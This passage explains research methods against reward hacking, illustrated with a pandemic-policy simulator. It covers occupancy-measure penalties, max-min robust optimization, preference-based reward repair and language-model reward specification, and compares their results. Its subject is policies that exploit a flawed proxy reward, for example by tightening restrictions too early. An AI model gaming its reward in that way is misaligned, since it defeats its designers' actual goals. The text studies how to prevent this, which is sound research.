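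Suppose that each day, whatever the situation, the base policy raises the stage with probability 0.10 and lowers it with probability 0.10. A new policy raises it with probability 0.15 and lowers it with probability 0.05. In the long run, the base policy spends 20% of its days at each of the five stages. The new policy spends 67% of its days at stage 4 and less than 1% at stage 0.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize changes in the *occupancy measure*, which is how often a policy visits each situation, or each situation and action together, over a whole run (with later days discounted). If μ is the new policy's occupancy measure and μ₀ is the base policy's, training maximizes

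proxy reward − λ · √χ², where χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)²/μ₀

and the sum runs over everything the policies visit. In the example, the chi-squared divergence χ² between the two action distributions is only 0.05 on any day. Between the shares of days at each stage it is 1.52, about thirty times as large.

In theory, the penalty strength λ should be σ√(1 − c²), where *c* is the proxy's correlation with the true reward and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. A better proxy therefore needs a weaker penalty. With this λ, any policy whose penalized score exceeds the base policy's score must also earn more true reward. The proof covers only policies that stay within what the base policy sometimes does. The paper also proves that almost no penalty on action distributions alone can give such a guarantee.

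They compared the chi-squared divergence with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is usually used in training chatbots. Chi-squared grows much faster as a policy spends more time in situations that are rare under the base policy. For example, if strict rules coincide with almost nobody being ill on 1% of days under the base policy and 20% under the new one, chi-squared is about 3.6 and KL about 0.43. If the base policy's share is only 0.1%, chi-squared rises to about 40 and KL to 0.88.

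The simulator has too many possible situations to count visits to each one, so a *discriminator* network estimates the ratio μ/μ₀. It is trained on days from both policies to tell which policy each day came from. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the ratio, so a day 20 times as common under the new policy would get an output of about 3. The training program turns this output into a deduction from that day's reward, updates the policy with PPO, collects new runs and trains the discriminator again.

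### How much the penalty helped

Laidlaw and colleagues trained each version with five random seeds and reported the median true reward. For each version, the last column of the table shows how much of the gap it closed between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

| Training | Median true reward | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −29.57 | worse than base |
| Base policy | −12.26 | 0% |
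| Action-distribution penalty, chi-squared | −12.29 | none |
| Action-distribution penalty, KL | −12.20 | 1% |
| State-action occupancy penalty, KL | −11.73 | 6% |
| State-action occupancy penalty, chi-squared | −11.17 | 11% |
| State occupancy penalty, chi-squared | −10.68 | 16% |
| State occupancy penalty, KL | −10.24 | 21% |
| True reward | −2.65 | 100% |

Both kinds of penalty prevented hacking, but the action-distribution penalties left the policy's performance about the same as at the start. The occupancy penalties improved it, though even the best closed only about a fifth of the gap (2.02 of 9.61 points). Like the detectors, the penalty counts against good departures as well as bad ones, and the large gap suggests that the best policies for this true reward behave quite differently from the strategies of 2020.

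The two best versions compare only the situations a policy reaches, not its actions. The guarantee covers these versions only if the reward does not depend on the action. Political cost depends on whether the policy raises the stage, so the guarantee applies in this environment only if the policy's observations include that change.

For each penalized score in the table, the authors tried several penalty strengths and picked the best using the true reward, which a designer would not have. This inflates the results for the state-occupancy penalties only slightly. With KL, the seven strongest of the 14 settings all had medians between −11.03 and −10.24. The seven weakest all failed, and one of them scored −58.08, far below training with no penalty. With chi-squared, six of the seven settings beat the base policy and the seventh scored just below it. A designer choosing a setting without the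 true reward would therefore be safer with chi-squared in this task, even though KL has the best single score.

A setting with a good median can also produce bad runs. At one of the successful KL settings, the standard deviation across seeds was 6.86, so at least one of the five policies must have done far worse than the median. A designer who trained only one policy could have gotten a bad one.

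The score of −29.57 shows how bad hacking can be in this environment, but it is weak evidence of how often hacking happens. Laidlaw and colleagues chose their training settings mainly so that policies would optimize the proxy well and hack it when there was no penalty, which is reasonable for testing a remedy.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng, of Tulane University, extended this work in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, published in April 2026. They observed that many different true rewards could have the same correlation with a given proxy. Their max-min method trains the policy to do as well as possible under whichever of these rewards is worst for it.

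Searching through every such reward would be impossible, but they derived a formula for the worst case. Let *G* be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations. Training then maximizes

c · G − √(1 − c²) · √(χ² − G²)

This objective is close to the earlier one, with two changes. First, subtracting G² removes from the penalty the part of the change in behaviour that the gain in proxy reward accounts for. Second, the penalty's weight relative to the gain is now √(1 − c²)/c, which grows much faster than before as the proxy gets worse. At a correlation of 0.9 the weight is 0.48, compared with 0.44 in the earlier method; at 0.3 it is 3.2, compared with 0.95.

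A linear version narrows the set of possible rewards by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known terms. It then searches for the worst weights. In the pandemic task, the known terms were the three in the proxy reward.

Liu and colleagues also reported that the earlier implementation updated the discriminator too few times. In the traffic environment, they found that the discriminator's loss stayed near 1.4, about what it would be if the discriminator could not tell the policies apart. Laidlaw and colleagues had found their discriminator accurate in the diabetes environment, so the problem may vary by task. The Tulane team reran the original method both as published and with more discriminator training.

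They used the same base policy and reward set-up as the earlier paper, so the true rewards are comparable, although the earlier figures are medians at the best penalty strength. The last column is an addition to their results and gives the political cost, which is the proxy reward minus the true reward.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward | Political cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −12.01 | −12.01 | 0 |
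| Earlier method, rerun | −12.84 | −10.61 | 2.23 |
| Earlier method, more discriminator training | −11.06 | −11.06 | 0 |
| Max-min | −11.01 | −11.01 | 0 |
| Linear max-min | −9.90 | −5.93 | 3.97 |

When rerun, the earlier method scored below the base policy on the true reward, which counts as reward hacking under the definition the method was meant to enforce. Training the discriminator more fixed this. The max-min policy scored only 0.05 higher than the fixed version, well within the margin of error, so most of the improvement in true reward seems to come from the better discriminator.

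The linear version has the best true reward but also the highest political cost. It gained 6.08 points on health and the economy and lost 3.97 to political cost. Its training guarded against wrong weights on the three reward terms it included, but the political term was not one of them. Under the worst weights for those three terms, it scored 0.65 on a scale where the base policy scores 0. Including the political term lowered this to −0.17.

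The max-min policy had a worst-case score of −63 on the same scale, compared with −5.3 million for the rerun of the earlier method. This is still far below the base policy's score, so the theory did not guarantee that the max-min policy would beat the base policy in this task, though in practice it did.

The base policy's identical scores reveal a problem for both methods. Political cost cannot be negative, so an average of zero means that the base policy practically never incurred any. This is unsurprising, because several of the strategies it imitates tighten only after ten people are infected, and political cost disappears once five are infected. The two rewards are therefore the same on the base policy's runs and their correlation is 1, so the formula for λ gives no penalty. The proof's other condition, that the new policy stay within what the base policy sometimes does, protects the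 designer.

Liu and colleagues chose the correlation by trying values from 0.1 to 0.9, rather than measuring it, and picked the one with the best worst-case score, which was 0.7 for the pandemic task. This avoids using the true reward, but assuming a higher correlation rules out more of the harmful rewards, which can make the worst case look better. They acknowledge that it is unclear which assumed correlation gives a meaningful worst case.

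### Repairing the reward with comparisons

Both of these methods restrain the policy and leave the flawed reward as it is. Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first posted in October 2025 and have since revised, instead adds a correction *g*, computed by a neural network, to each day's proxy reward. Ideally *g* would be zero on most days and strongly negative when the government tightens restrictions too early.

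PBRR learns the correction in rounds. Each round trains a policy on the current corrected reward, runs both that policy and the base policy, and collects judgments of which run is better in pairs of these runs. It then refits *g* to all the judgments so far. Comparing against the base policy is useful because a hacking policy's runs look very different from ordinary ones, so the judgments quickly show what is wrong with them.

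The answers alone do not determine *g*. If a person prefers run A to run B but the proxy ranks B higher, the correction could raise A's score or lower B's. PBRR favours lowering B's by penalizing any correction to the preferred run. It also discourages corrections to either run when the original proxy ranked the pair correctly. PBRR weakens both biases over the rounds in case they are misguided.

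This design suits proxies that overestimate the true reward, such as the COVID proxy. That proxy omits a term that can only lower the reward, so it never scores a day below the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried proxies that did not always overestimate the true reward, and PBRR still did better than the alternatives.

The pandemic experiment compared PBRR with five other methods over three seeds and 192-day runs. One of the five used the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties, and others learned a reward from scratch. On a scale where the base policy scored 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scored 1, PBRR finished above 0. It was well ahead of all five methods after two corrections, and it matched or beat them at the end with less fluctuation between rounds. It beat each of them by a statistically significant margin in at least one round, which is a fairly lenient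 test when there are several rounds to choose from. Training longer on the repaired reward did not bring the hacking back in this task, and PBRR remained competitive even when a randomly initialized policy replaced the base policy.

No people took part in the comparisons. A program computed each run's true reward and chose between the runs at random, with a probability that depended on the difference:

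P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(A's true reward − B's true reward))

The better run has a 62% chance of being preferred when the two runs differ by half a point, and an 88% chance when they differ by 2 points. Raising the stage once when nobody is ill lowers the true reward by 10 points. If two runs differed only in that, a labeller following this rule would prefer the wrong one about once in 22,000 comparisons. Real people reading 192 days of case counts and restrictions would surely make more mistakes, and they would disagree about how much an early closure matters. The experiment shows that PBRR can recover a missing term from a labeller who applies it consistently.

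The authors also prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the base policy. The proof assumes error-free answers that compare runs by how far each fell short of the best possible decisions. In the experiments, the simulated answers were noisy and compared runs by total reward, so the proof does not strictly apply.

### Writing the reward before any run

PBRR must train and run a policy before each round of questions. With a real government, that would mean trying out bad policies on people. In September 2026, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill used the pandemic, diabetes and traffic tasks to study how to specify a reward without running any policy.

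When Gemini 3 was asked to write a reward from a description of the goal, the result often matched the true reward poorly across the three tasks. Even an extremely detailed description of the true reward often led to no better a match than no description.

Their alternative, Experience-free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), gives the language model a smaller role. Two copies of the model, one playing a stakeholder and one a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a few measurable quantities, such as the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the rules. They also guess a plausible range for each quantity's total over a run. EARS then makes up pairs of runs by drawing totals from those ranges. One run might have few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown, and the other more cases under looser rules. A labeller picks the better run, and EARS looks for weights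 on the quantities that fit these choices. It chooses pairs for which the remaining candidate weightings give the most conflicting rankings, and it varies at most two quantities at a time to keep the comparisons easy.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ranked 500 simulated runs by the learned reward and by the true reward, then computed how well the rankings agreed. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a reward that puts 90% of pairs in the right order scores 0.8. EARS matched the true reward much better than the rewards the model wrote directly, whether the labels came from the true reward or from a language model using a written specification. With labels from the true reward, EARS needed about as few comparisons as a method that learned from real runs.

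EARS depends on the conversation producing the right quantities. Totals for critical cases and strictness do not show whether a government tightened restrictions while few people were ill, so no weighting of them could reproduce political cost. The model would have to propose a separate quantity for unpopular tightening, the consideration that the proxy's designers left out.

The 500 test runs came from policies at different points in training on the true reward. That training discourages early tightening, so runs from later in training probably contain little of it. A reward that leaves out political cost could therefore rank the runs almost perfectly, a weakness this test shares with the 2022 correlation test.
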